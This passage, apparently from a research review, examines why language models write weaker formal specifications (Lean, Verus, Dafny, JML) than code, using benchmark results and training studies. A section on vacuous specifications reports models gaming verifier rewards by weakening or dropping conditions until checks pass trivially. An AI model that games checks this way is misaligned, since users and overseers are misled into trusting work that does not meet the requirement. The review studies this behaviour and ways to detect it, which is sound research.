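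They trained two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, on each set. They then tested both models on Verina without a repair procedure. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

| Model and training | Code | Specification | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 25.3 | 14.7 | 10.6 |
| 4B, finished specifications only | 18.0 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
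| 4B, full set | 43.5 | 22.8 | 20.7 |
| 4B, without test construction | 35.4 | 30.3 | 5.1 |
| 30B, before training | 39.7 | 29.4 | 10.3 |
| 30B, finished specifications only | 41.5 | 30.4 | 11.1 |
| 30B, full set | 61.2 | 43.5 | 17.7 |
| 30B, without test construction | 58.7 | 47.6 | 11.1 |

Training clearly helped. The paper's headline gains are 15.6 to 18.2 points on specifications and 18.2 to 21.5 points on code, but no single model achieved both. The specification gains came from training on the set without test construction, and the code gains came from training on the full set.

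The effect on the gap depended on the training set. Training on the full set widened it from about 10 points to 18 for the larger model and 21 for the smaller. Training on the set without test construction halved the gap for the smaller model and left it almost unchanged for the larger one. When the researchers allowed ten attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt was right, training on either set widened the gap for both models, from 12 points to at least 20 for the 30B model.

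Although the training was about specifications, code improved as much or more in most of the comparisons. If scarce data explained the gap, specifications should have improved more. The most likely reason is that the examples taught the models Lean, which they needed for both tasks. Results on Python support this explanation, because the 4B model became much better at writing Lean but not consistently better at programming. After training on the set without test construction, it gained 10 points on Verina's code task. On two standard tests of Python programming, it gained 6 points on one and lost 5 on the other.

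Training only on finished specifications hurt the 4B model on both tasks and raised the 30B model's scores by less than 2 points. The larger training sets added the steps from a description to a specification but no new problems, because all three sets derive from the same 6,842 specifications. Ye and colleagues conclude that these intermediate steps matter more than the finished specifications, and their results support this. If they are right, a large public library of specifications might help less than the scarcity view suggests, because it would contain only finished specifications.

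This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of training data from the effect of its kind, because the larger sets have 18 and 50 times as many examples as the smallest. A fairer test would include a training set of 100,000 or more different finished specifications, which the study lacks. All the examples also came from a stronger model, so training on them may have transferred some of that model's general ability along with its knowledge of specifications. Both trained models still score well below the best models, for which the shortage of examples may matter less. Claude Opus 4.5, with no extra training, rose from 59.0% to 86.6% on Verina's specifications when it could use the repair procedure, so much of its shortfall in a single attempt could be fixed without more training data.

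### Assertions in a language models know well

Lean, Verus and TLA+ are unfamiliar to models, so poor scores in them could reflect either the notation or the task itself. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) had models write specifications in Python, which they know extremely well, by inserting assertions into a given program. An assertion is a condition that must be true whenever execution reaches its line, for example that a list is sorted before the program starts merging its elements.

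They used three Qwen2.5-Coder models. Before any extra training, between 79% and 90% of the models' assertions were valid, runnable Python. But the assertions were often too strict, failing on correct programs, and even more often too loose. When the researchers introduced bugs by making small changes to correct programs, the assertions caught only 17% to 26% of the faulty versions they could have caught. Some assertions were trivially true, such as a check that a list's length is at least zero.

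Le-Anh and colleagues then trained the models on assertions written by another model, keeping only those that held on every correct run that reached them and caught at least 90% of any relevant bugs. They tested the resulting system, SpecCoder, on 150 problems from Codeforces, whereas the training problems came from a LeetCode-style site.

| Model | Holds on correct runs, before → after | Bugs caught, before → after |
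|---|---|---|
| 7B | 28% → 44% | 17% → 78% |
| 14B | 52% → 65% | 20% → 77% |
| 32B | 63% → 81% | 26% → 68% |

After training, the assertions were too loose much less often and too strict somewhat less often. The 32B model's postconditions also improved. The share that held on correct runs rose from 77% to 90%, and the share of bugs they caught rose from 24% to 46%. The 7B model's postconditions caught far more bugs after training but held on correct runs no more often.

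The models could already write Python assertions, so an unfamiliar notation cannot explain why their assertions were weak. Their training data may instead have contained few assertions strict enough to catch a subtle bug, since programmers have little reason to write many of them. Training the models on such assertions helped a great deal, which is the best experimental support for the scarcity view.

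These results give the view only limited support. Some of the improvement may be specific to artificial bugs, because the training filter selected assertions for catching them and the test measured much the same thing. Writing assertions for a given program is also easier in one respect than specifying a program from a description, because the model can consult the code. Although the training data included examples of writing whole programs, Le-Anh and colleagues report no scores for that task, so their results cannot show whether the gap between code and specifications narrowed.

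### What scarcity leaves open

A model trained on too few examples might not know the syntax, might not know how strict a specification has to be, or might be unable to work out the right condition at all. The scarcity explanation doesn't distinguish between these deficits, and the experiments suggest that different models have different ones. VeriSpecGen's training seems mainly to have taught Lean, while SpecCoder's taught models that already knew Python well to write stricter conditions. More data helped in both cases, but the kind of data needed would differ.

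The view is also hard to refute, because the companies behind the strongest models do not fully disclose their training data. If one model writes far better specifications than another, a defender of the view can always suppose that it saw more of them. A model may even have seen more specifications than public collections contain, since a company can generate them, as VeriSpecGen did. GPT-5.5's large lead on VeriContest might reflect such training, but the published results cannot confirm it.

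Specifications are also rare partly because people find them difficult to write. Experts tend to produce few examples of any notation or task they find hard. Models will tend to do badly on such material whether the cause is the shortage or the difficulty, so a low score is not enough to determine which one is responsible.

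## The view that specifications demand more mathematical reasoning

One view is that models write worse specifications than programs because specifications demand more mathematical reasoning. A program has to produce one right answer for each input, whereas a specification has to accept every right answer and reject every wrong one. Describing all the right answers is closer to mathematics than to ordinary programming. Ye and colleagues lean towards this view. They argue that Lean and Dafny pose much the same challenge because the difficulty lies in stating the right properties, not in the syntax.

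If this view is right, models should find postconditions harder than preconditions, and their specification scores should fall faster than their code scores as problems get harder. Models that are good at other kinds of formal reasoning, such as proof, should also write good specifications.

### One right answer or all of them

Agarwal and colleagues state the difference in terms of the set `R` of all pairs `(x, y)` in which `x` is a valid input and `y` is a correct output for it. A program `p` is correct if `(x, p(x))` is in `R` for every valid `x`. A specification defines its own set of pairs, `R′`, and is sound and complete only if `R′ = R`.

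Suppose the task is to find any two positions in an array whose elements add up to a target. For [1, 2, 3, 4] and a target of 5, positions 0 and 3 are a correct answer, and so are positions 1 and 2. A program that returns the first pair it finds is correct, but a specification that accepts only that pair is too strict. Even when each input has only one correct output, the specification has to rule out every other output.

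Specifications usually use the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) to make claims about a whole collection, which may be enormous or infinite. A loop in a program, by contrast, deals with one element at a time.

One of Verina's tasks, finding the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, shows how much writing code can differ from writing a specification. A subsequence is what remains after deleting any number of elements without reordering the rest. The longest increasing subsequences of [3, 1, 4, 2, 5], such as [3, 4, 5] and [1, 2, 5], have three elements, so the answer is 3.

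A short program can compute this by going through the list from left to right and recording, for each element, the length of the longest increasing subsequence that ends there. That length is 1 if no earlier element is smaller. Otherwise, it is one more than the largest number recorded for any earlier, smaller element. For the example, the program records 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and returns the largest, 3.

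The specification has to say what "longest" means. Write `Inc(s, a)` for the statement that `s` is a subsequence of the list `a` and that each element of `s` is larger than the one before. The postcondition for a result `r` then has two clauses:

1. `∃ s. Inc(s, a) ∧ length(s) = r`. Some increasing subsequence has length `r`.
2. `∀ s. Inc(s, a) ⇒ length(s) ≤ r`. No increasing subsequence is longer.

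Without the first clause, the postcondition would accept 100 for the example, and without the second it would accept 0, 1 and 2. There are 32 ways to choose elements from a list of five and over a million from a list of twenty. The second clause covers all of these choices, although the program never examines most of them. For this task, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a postcondition with a "for all" over every possible list of integers, and Ye and colleagues could not establish whether it was correct with their automatic tests.

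The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The two clauses only spell out the ordinary meaning of "longest", and someone with no idea how to compute the answer could write them. Writing the program requires the insight that one can build the best subsequence ending at an element by extending the best one ending at some earlier element. Proving that the program satisfies the second clause is harder still. Xie and colleagues dropped 354 problems from VeriContest because they could not verify them in time. In 159 of these, the obstacle was proving that an algorithm of this kind, or a greedy one that takes the best-looking option at each step, finds the best answer.

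The view requires that stating what counts as a correct output be difficult in itself, apart from finding an algorithm and proving that it works. The presence of quantifiers in specifications isn't enough to show this. Stating correctness is plausibly difficult when a description leaves special cases implicit, or when several clauses must together exclude every wrong output. But the longest increasing subsequence is also a textbook problem, and a model that has seen the program many times doesn't need the insight behind it.

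### Preconditions and postconditions

All ten models in Verina did worse on postconditions than on preconditions. Their postconditions were more often too loose and also more often too strict. Ye and colleagues conclude that complex relationships between inputs and outputs are much harder for models to express than limits on inputs. The detailed results for o3, given as percentages of its attempts, are more complicated.

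| Result for o3 | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Passed the check for looseness | 82.0 | 60.2 |
| Shown to be too loose | 9.6 | 1.8 |
| Looseness undecided | 2.1 | 14.9 |
| Passed the check for strictness | 88.7 | 57.1 |
| Shown to be too strict | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Strictness undecided | 3.5 | 17.5 |

The tests showed that about 2% of o3's postconditions were too loose and about 2% were too strict. They found preconditions too loose five times as often as postconditions. Almost all of the shortfall on postconditions comes from Lean code that did not compile and from cases the evaluator could not decide.

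Difficult reasoning could still cause both. Models have more chances to write invalid Lean when a condition is complicated, and Ye and colleagues note that the more capable models often write more complicated conditions, which are harder to test. Verina's tests also miss many faults. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of tests more than 83-fold, and GPT-5.5's specification score fell from 68.78% to 44.44%. The true share of wrong postconditions is therefore probably well above 2%, but Verina's results do not show that poor reasoning is why models struggle to write postconditions.

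The results from VeriContest are mixed. Of GPT-5.5's failed specifications, 19.3% had a fault only in the precondition and 6.4% only in the postcondition. Of Claude Opus 4.7's, 14.3% had a fault only in the precondition and 27.8% only in the postcondition. Most preconditions in VeriContest are simple limits on sizes and values, so mathematical difficulty is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's errors in them. However, Xie and colleagues tried to prove preconditions equivalent to the reference but checked most postconditions only by testing, so some faulty postconditions may have gone undetected.

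### Scores on harder problems

Xie and colleagues also report two models' pass@1 scores, in percent, by problem difficulty. LeetCode labels its problems Easy, Medium or Hard, and Codeforces gives harder problems higher ratings.

| Problems | Number | GPT-5.5 code | GPT-5.5 specification | Sonnet 4.6 code | Sonnet 4.6 specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeetCode Easy | 359 | 95.8 | 66.6 | 98.9 | 25.9 |
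| LeetCode Medium | 302 | 98.3 | 54.6 | 95.0 | 16.2 |
| LeetCode Hard | 61 | 98.4 | 57.4 | 91.8 | 8.2 |
| Codeforces 800–1000 | 158 | 98.1 | 51.3 | 91.8 | 14.6 |
| Codeforces 1100–1300 | 72 | 98.6 | 51.4 | 77.8 | 2.8 |
| Codeforces 1400–1900 | 54 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 3.7 |

GPT-5.5's specification score halves between the easiest LeetCode problems and the hardest Codeforces ones, while its code score stays above 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores fall on both tasks, but proportionally far more on specifications. These results fit the view that harder problems require more reasoning in the specification than in the code.

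The decline is uneven. GPT-5.5 does slightly better on LeetCode's Hard problems than on its Medium ones, and it scores about the same on the two easier Codeforces groups. Its 33.3% on the hardest group represents 18 of 54 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. The full drop from 66.6% to 33.3% is too large to be chance, but it spans two websites whose problems differ in more than difficulty.

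GPT-5.5's flat code score is also hard to interpret because it is already near the maximum. The solutions to these problems are public, and Xie and colleagues acknowledge that models may have been trained on some of them. A model that has memorized an algorithm may easily solve a problem that is hard for a person who must invent it. Verus specifications for these problems are much rarer, so the scarcity view can also explain the pattern.

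The reference specifications offer better evidence for the reasoning view, because harder problems tend to need logically richer ones. Xie and colleagues built a tool that turns a postcondition into a program that can check outputs. It can't handle some of the more expressive statements, including a "for all" that ranges over sequences, as in the subsequence example. It failed on 5.3% of the postconditions for LeetCode's Easy problems, 12.3% for Medium and 18.0% for Hard. On Codeforces, it failed on 27% for problems rated up to 1300 and 41% for those rated higher.

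This may also be why GPT-5.5's specification score is 15 points lower on the easiest Codeforces problems than on the easiest LeetCode ones. The two groups should be about equally easy to program, and GPT-5.5 programs both almost perfectly, but the Codeforces problems more often need the richer kind of specification. This is only a correlation across a handful of groups, though it fits the idea that scores depend on what a specification has to express rather than on how hard the algorithm is to find.

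Verina shows a similar contrast between code and specifications. Its problems from students are harder than those from existing Dafny collections. From the easier set to the harder one, o3's code score fell from 75.9% to 68.4%, while the share of its postconditions that passed the check for looseness fell from 73.4% to 43.0%. Two-thirds of that 30-point drop came from postconditions that did not compile, so the result again does not show whether the difficulty was working out the condition or writing it in Lean.

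### FormalBench

*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) is the largest study to frame specification writing as a test of reasoning. Le-Cong, Le and Murray built its benchmark, FormalBench, from 700 short Java programs. They started with 966 model-generated programs, kept the 824 that passed an existing set of tests, and then checked by hand that each remaining program matched its description. A model being tested receives a program and has to add specifications in JML, a notation for Java that serves the same purpose as Verus's `requires` and `ensures`.

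They scored the results for consistency and completeness. For consistency, the verifier OpenJML checks whether the program satisfies the specification, and returns success, failure or "unknown". For completeness, they make many copies of the program, each with a small bug, and count the share that no longer verify. If most of the buggy copies still verify, the specification is too loose. To test the completeness score, they had people judge 20 specifications. The score averaged 0.91 for those that people considered complete and 0.77 for the rest.

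Without worked examples, GPT-4o did best, with 11.2% of its specifications verified and 56.4% failing. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest success rate with any prompt, 16.6%, when given examples and instructions that split the task into steps. Its specifications caught 89.6% of the bugs. Models did best on programs without loops. On programs with loops, fewer than 10% of specifications were verified, and better prompts helped little. Le-Cong and colleagues conclude that models lack the inductive reasoning needed to show that something stays true however many times a loop runs.

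Le-Cong and colleagues also rewrote programs without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another. For between 27% and 39% of the rewritten versions, the models failed to produce a specification that verified, although they had succeeded on the original program. Le-Cong and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on surface patterns instead of meaning. But the models' overall success rates fell by less than two percentage points, so rewriting must also have turned many failures into successes. Part of the instability is probably due to randomness in how the models sampled their answers.

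FormalBench is weaker evidence about specifications than it first appears, because the models also had to write part of the proof. In one example, a method adds 2 to a number `num` in a loop that runs `t` times. The postcondition is just that the result equals `num + 2t`. To verify it, OpenJML also needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds at the start of every pass. Here, it is that the running total equals `num + 2(i − 1)` at the start of pass `i`. A model that writes a perfect postcondition but a poor invariant fails the task.

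Some correct postconditions fail too. For a method that counts the 1s in the binary forms of all numbers up to `n`, a model described the result as a sum over those numbers. This is a natural description, but verifiers of this kind generally can't reason about such sums. Using unsupported operators such as sums was the most common kind of failure after syntax errors.

The same difficulty affects other studies that judge specifications by whether a program verifies. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that 31.4% of 2,727 outputs verified, but only 11.4% of those for functions with loops. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that when verification fails, it is often unclear whether the specification was wrong or the proof was too weak. The low rate for functions with loops is therefore better evidence that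 models were bad at proofs than that they could not specify what a program should do.

FormalBench includes one fairly direct test of whether more reasoning helps, using OpenAI's o3-mini, which has settings for how much it reasons before answering. At the low setting, 8.6% of its specifications verified, compared with 10.6% at the high setting. Completeness was 94.1% at the low setting, 83.5% at the default setting in between, and 97.2% at the high setting, so it showed no clear trend. All of the models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may make better use of extra reasoning.

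### Proof scores and specification scores

If general skill at formal reasoning explained the specification scores, models that write better specifications should also write better proofs. VeriContest tests both. In its proof task, a model receives the reference specification and a correct program, and only has to add what Verus needs to verify the program.

| Model | Specification (%) | Proof (%) |
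|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57.16 | 13.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.24 | 12.52 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 22.66 | 6.16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.56 | 12.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.30 | 13.52 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.40 | 4.57 |

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro score almost the same on proofs, but GPT-5.5 writes more than three times as many correct specifications as Sonnet 4.6 and two and a half times as many as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3 Flash matches Gemini 3.1 Pro on specifications, though its proof score is less than half as high. One general reasoning skill can't explain these results unless something else also affects at least one of the two scores.

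The proof task fails any attempt that changes the program or the specification, and this accounted for 36.0% of GPT-5.5's failures and 26.0% of Sonnet's. Leaving those attempts out would raise GPT-5.5's score to about 20% and Sonnet's to about 17%, still far from a threefold difference. Low scores can also hide differences between models, but more attempts did not reveal any. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5% in at least one of ten attempts, and the other two models each proved 21.5%.

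Even within a single model, problems that are easier to prove are evidently not always easier to specify. GPT-5.5 proved 30.4% of the easiest Codeforces problems and 16.7% of the easiest LeetCode ones, but it wrote correct specifications for 51.3% and 66.6%, respectively. Sonnet also did better on Codeforces for proofs (25.9% against 15.0%) and on LeetCode for specifications (25.9% against 14.6%).

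A defender of the view can reply that proofs and specifications call for different kinds of reasoning. A proof in Verus requires loop invariants and hints for an automatic solver, while a specification requires turning a description into conditions that leave nothing out. This reply is reasonable, but it is much narrower than the original claim. If the relevant skill is turning English into logic, it is hard to tell a lack of reasoning from a lack of practice, and the view becomes harder to distinguish from the scarcity view.

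Results with tools also suggest that models can often do the necessary reasoning. Agarwal and colleagues let models run Verus and test their drafts on sample cases while writing specifications for 581 Codeforces problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of them right, compared with 22.56% on VeriContest, where it had one attempt and no tools. The tools don't account for the whole difference, because the problems and scoring also differ, and the longer process gives a model more opportunity to reason. Still, a model that can correctly specify more than three-quarters of a set of contest problems has the basic ability to describe all the right answers to a problem.

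### What progress in mathematics implies

Proof scores on program benchmarks are a poor guide to how well AI can reason mathematically. *Running Claude Opus 4.5 on the Verina Benchmark* (2026) describes a program that adds 3 to one element of an array, sets another to 516 and leaves the rest unchanged, with a specification that requires exactly this. Claude Opus 4.5 could not prove in Lean that the program satisfies the specification, because the proof, though trivial in principle, is long. According to the post, an automatic solver of the kind behind Dafny would prove it easily. A failure like this reflects the tedium of working in a particular system more than a lack of mathematical insight.

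Ye and colleagues' proof scores date from 2025. Goedel Prover V2, a model trained to prove theorems, had the highest score on a single attempt, 11.2%, compared with 4.9% for o3. With up to 64 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages, the best score rose to 20.1%. AI systems have since solved major open problems in mathematics, in some cases with proofs checked in Lean.

That progress makes it hard to argue that AI in general lacks the mathematical ability that specifications require. The conditions in a typical contest problem are far simpler than the statements and arguments of research mathematics. If a system that can prove research-level theorems still wrote poor specifications for contest problems, the cause would almost certainly be something other than a lack of mathematical ability.

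But nobody has published specification scores for those systems, so nobody knows whether they write poor specifications. If they write excellent ones, better reasoning may already have closed part of the gap. Their success at proving theorems doesn't settle the question, because someone proving a famous conjecture usually starts from a statement that mathematicians have already made precise. Lean also rejects every faulty proof, so a system can keep trying until one passes. A model writing a specification has to produce the precise statement itself, without any such check on whether it is the right one.

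## The view that models cannot check specifications as they check code

Programmers can run their code to see whether it gives the right answers. Language models get the same kind of feedback on code in training, where passing tests earns a reward, and in use, where an agent runs its program and fixes what fails. They get much less feedback on specifications. A compiler can report that a specification is badly formed, and a verifier can report that a program violates it, but neither reports that the specification leaves out something the user wanted. On this view, models write poor specifications because they have rarely received feedback on which ones were wrong.

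If this view is right, models that rely only on a verifier should drift towards loose specifications, and models that can test their specifications should improve a great deal.

### Test results as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For code, the score usually comes from running tests, as Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends using test results wherever they are available, because they are fairly easy to obtain and reflect correctness more accurately than other rewards. People do not have to write the tests. In *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a small model wrote the tests for training a larger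 one, which improved about as much as it did with ground-truth tests.

Models can also be trained on code using static checks, which examine a program without running it. Ouyang and colleagues compared five rewards on four models and found that one based on static checks was a strong alternative to test results and improved three of the models. Specifications can be checked statically too. The view is therefore a more plausible explanation of why models write well-formed specifications with the wrong meaning than of why they write badly formed ones.

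The obvious way to train a model to write specifications with the right meaning is to reward it when a verifier confirms that a given program satisfies its specification. *Re:Form* (2025) describes training a model this way in Dafny. The model learned to get the reward by writing weak specifications that passed trivially. The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference specification. This requires a reference for every training problem, so a shortage of specifications also limits the feedback available for training.

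SpecRL, Huang and colleagues' training method, avoids this problem by using wrong outputs. A language model proposes inputs for an existing program, the program runs on them, and the model changes the results into plausible wrong ones. One of their examples is a function that returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. The wrong outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty array.

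Suppose a specification excludes empty arrays and requires only that the result be at least as large as every element. It rejects one of the four wrong outputs, the 3, and scores 0.25. A better specification allows empty arrays and, for nonempty ones, also requires the result to be an element of the array. It rejects three of the four and scores 0.75. The verifier accepts both specifications, so a reward based only on its verdict would be the same for both.

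On a benchmark unlike its training data, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SpecRL had 50% more verification successes and a 26% higher completeness score, in relative terms, than one trained only on examples. So a test-based reward for specifications is possible. But SpecRL measures a specification against the program, even if the program has bugs. The models also wrote specifications for existing code rather than from a description, and the results do not show whether such training narrows the gap between code and specification scores.

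### Specifications that verify because they require little

As *VerusEval* (2026) points out, any program passes verification if no input satisfies the precondition or if every output satisfies the postcondition. Dropping even one clause from the postcondition also makes verification easier, because the model has less to prove.

Verus's verdicts can mislead. For the VeriContest problem of locating a number in a sorted array, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a postcondition that required only a result of length two, and Verus accepted the proof. GPT-5.5 wrote a much stronger specification for the same problem, requiring the array to be sorted and any returned positions to lie within the array and contain the number sought. Verus rejected GPT-5.5's program because the proof did not connect the sorted order closely enough to what happens in the loop. Xie and colleagues present the two attempts as different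 kinds of failure, but a model trained only on Verus's verdicts would learn to prefer the nearly empty specification.

In *Path2Spec*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often vacuous specifications pass verification in SpecGen, an earlier tool that writes specifications for Java programs and revises them in response to a verifier's error messages. They counted as vacuous any specification with no postcondition or only `ensures true`. Depending on the benchmark, 25% to 33% of SpecGen's verified specifications were vacuous when it used GPT-3.5-turbo, and 13% to 19% when it used DeepSeek-R1. They argue that when a program is too complex for the model, the model weakens or drops conditions until the verifier accepts what is left.

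They also compared SpecGen's output with human-written specifications for 125 programs, divided into 173 pairs of preconditions and postconditions. With GPT-3.5-turbo, 107 of SpecGen's pairs verified. Of these, 37 required less of the program than the human version did, 29 were stronger in one half and weaker in the other or could not be compared, and only 41 were at least as strong in both halves. With GPT-5, 135 pairs verified and 21 of them were weaker, so the weaker share fell from 35% to 16%. Better models evidently write specifications that are too weak less often, even with the same tool and verifier.

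Path2Spec prompts a model to describe each route through a program separately, such as each branch of an `if` statement, and then combines the results. In a version that made no repairs after verification, none of the specifications that verified were vacuous. This fits the idea that repairing a specification to satisfy a verifier tends to make it looser, but the version also differed from SpecGen in describing each route separately, so either difference could explain the result.

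Other pipelines have a similar problem. *Verified but Vacuous* reproduces one that writes programs in Dafny before translating them. On one set of problems, Dafny accepted 9,731 samples, but only about 11% contained any postcondition. The others recorded expected results in statements that Dafny assumes rather than proves.

*AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) used verifier messages and a second language model to repair specifications, and eventually verified 119 of 120 Java programs. On average, the specifications caught only 60.33% of small bugs planted in the programs. The verified specifications were probably stricter than that figure suggests, because only 69.32% of individual runs ended in verification and failed runs appear to count as catching no bugs.

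Human experts also miss omissions in a specification that a verifier cannot detect. *DafnyCert* (2026) describes an earlier study of three verified distributed systems, in which researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests and the system still verified. Another group studied six verified Dafny systems and found ten specification bugs, each of which let an incorrect program pass. The lack of a check therefore makes specifications harder to write for people as well as models.

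### Programs that verify but miss requirements

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the problem arises when a model writes both the specification and the program. Its benchmark, VeriCodeBench, has 400 tasks, 100 each in C, Java, Rust and Python. The model receives an English requirement and a function signature, writes a specification, and then writes a program to satisfy it. It cannot change the specification once it starts on the program.

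For each task, the researchers wrote a list of conditions that the specification should cover. A solver then looks for clauses in the model's specification that together imply each condition on the output. For conditions on the input, the solver checks the reverse implication, so a model gets no credit for excluding inputs that the program should handle. For example, one Python function returns `x` if a flag is true and `y` if it is false. A specification that covers only the first case scores one half. A task counts as a joint success only if the program verifies and the specification covers the whole list.

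The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi-K2.7-Code. On average, 71.0% of programs verified against the model's own specification, but only 44.1% of tasks were joint successes. So the specifications for nearly two in five verified programs missed at least one requirement.

In C, 56% of programs verified but only 17% of tasks were joint successes, compared with 75% and 63% in Python. The tasks differ between languages, but C specifications often have to describe how a function uses memory and what it leaves unchanged, so there is more for a model to omit. These omissions may not affect the verification rate at all. Kimi verified 91 of its 100 Rust programs with its own specifications and 91 with the researchers', but its own specifications covered every requirement in only 57 of those cases.

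The true share of faulty specifications may be somewhat lower, because the solver gives no credit for clauses it cannot interpret and some of the required conditions are only implicit in the English. But the coverage score does not check whether a postcondition is too strict.

Qian and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the results. In the first, the model listed the requirement's constraints before writing the specification, then reviewed the specification against that list. In the second, the model used the verifier's messages to repair the program and its proof hints, but not the specification. The table gives average percentages across the four models and four languages.

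| Method | Requirements covered | Programs verified | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.6 | 71.0 | 44.1 |
| Constraints first | 77.6 | 65.6 | 45.6 |
| Repair from verifier messages | 71.6 | 80.3 | 46.8 |
| Both | 77.6 | 75.7 | 49.1 |

Repair raised the verification rate by 9 points but joint success by less than 3. For DeepSeek V3.2 in C, verified programs rose from 34 to 60, while joint successes rose only from 8 to 11. Repair could not have improved the specification's coverage because the specification was fixed. A verification rate can therefore rise much more than the share of programs that do what the user asked.

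Extracting constraints first improved coverage, but fewer programs verified. In one C task, a function adds the number at one memory location to the number at another. After extracting constraints, Claude Sonnet 5 added a clause requiring the first number to stay the same. The verifier could not prove this because the two locations could be the same. The shorter specification had verified, and both versions covered the researchers' whole list, so the extra clause turned a success into a failure. A model that specifies more thus tends to fail verification more often, even when the additions are sensible.

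### Looking for omissions directly

Tools can detect some loose specifications. When Xie and colleagues built VeriContest, they used a tool that executes postconditions to test 854 draft specifications on wrong outputs. They found that 60 were too loose, even though Verus had already verified a program against every draft. The draft for the sorted-array problem, for example, accepted the wrong output [−9, −8] as a pair of positions.

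DafnyCert searches for the same fault without a prepared set of wrong outputs. It makes small changes to a program, keeps the changed versions that still verify, and looks for inputs on which they behave differently from the original. Such an input proves that the specification allows more than one behaviour, but deciding whether that is a fault requires the task description or the user's judgment, because a task may have several correct answers. For example, if the user will accept any pair of positions whose elements add up to a target, two programs that return different pairs can both be right.

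A second language model could compare the specification with the description, but it would be less reliable than tests. Agarwal and colleagues found that a model used this way missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) adds a similar check after verification, to reject specifications that cover only properties such as memory safety or the range of the result. The check is lenient, since it accepts a specification that covers just one branch of the required behaviour.

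The view is correct only in that no tool can detect an omission by examining the specification alone. A check also needs examples of right and wrong behaviour, which someone or something has to supply.

### VeriSpecGen's loop

In VeriSpecGen, Ye and colleagues had a language model produce those examples itself. (The training sets discussed earlier came from much the same procedure.) One of their examples is a task to find the most frequent element of a list, with a rule for breaking ties. The procedure works as follows:

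1. The model splits the description into separate requirements. Here, the list must not be empty, the result must occur at least as often as any other element, and ties must follow the rule. A language model reviews the list of requirements.
2. For each requirement, the model writes tests of three kinds: valid inputs with correct outputs, valid inputs with wrong outputs, and invalid inputs. A reference program supplies the correct outputs, and the model alters them to make wrong ones. Each test carries a label for the requirement it concerns.
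3. The model writes a specification in Lean, with separate clauses for separate requirements where possible. Lean's automation then tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test, or to prove that it does not. If neither attempt succeeds, a language model judges the test.
4. When a test fails, its label identifies the requirement involved, and the model repairs the corresponding clause. For the list [1, 2], both elements occur once and the rule makes 2 the wrong answer. If the specification accepts 2, the model knows to repair the clause about ties.
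5. Once every test passes, the model writes harder tests intended to break the specification. Any that succeed lead to further repairs.

On Verina's specification task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.0% in a single attempt and 86.6% with this loop, which allowed up to 25 rounds and 60 tests per problem. The loop had no access to Verina's own tests. Qwen3-Coder-480B also improved, from 36.7% to 68.5%, but the much smaller Qwen3-4B rose only from 15.8% to 23.0%. Ye and colleagues suggest that a model has to reason fairly well to use the feedback.

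The 86.6% may be too high, given how far GPT-5.5's score fell when Bai and colleagues expanded Verina's tests. The loop also checks specifications with the same three kinds of test that Verina uses for scoring, so it may be better at removing the faults that Verina detects than other faults.

### How much of the gain comes from feedback

The loop adds more computation, an analysis of the requirements, and test results. To separate their effects, Ye and colleagues ran simpler versions with the same limits on rounds and tests. The table gives the scores in percent for Opus 4.5 and the weaker Qwen3-Coder-30B.

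| Version | Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| Model reviews and revises its own work, without tests | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Tests, but no split into requirements | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| Full loop without the harder tests | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| Full loop | 86.6 | 50.3 |

Opus 4.5 gained 13.2 points, almost half of the total improvement, from reviewing its own work without running any tests. It could therefore recognise and fix many of its mistakes when it looked again. Replacing self-review with tests added only 1.6 points, or about three of the 189 tasks. Splitting the description into requirements and tracing failures to them added another 7.2 points, and the harder tests in the last step added 5.6.

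Self-review made Qwen3-Coder-30B's specifications slightly worse, and plain test results made them much worse. Its score rose only when the feedback identified which requirement each failure concerned. If the main obstacle were a lack of test results, supplying them should have helped this model.

A defender of the view can reply that feedback has to be specific to be useful. A weak model may not be able to work out which clause to change if it learns only that its specification accepted a wrong output. This reply is reasonable, and the Qwen results support it. But the version that made failures specific also introduced the split into requirements, which could help without any tests by making the model more likely to consider special cases. Ye and colleagues did not try the split on its own. In VeriCodeBench, extracting constraints raised coverage by 6 points with no tests of the specification,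 which gives a rough idea of the split's effect. The tasks and scoring are too different to subtract one result from the other.

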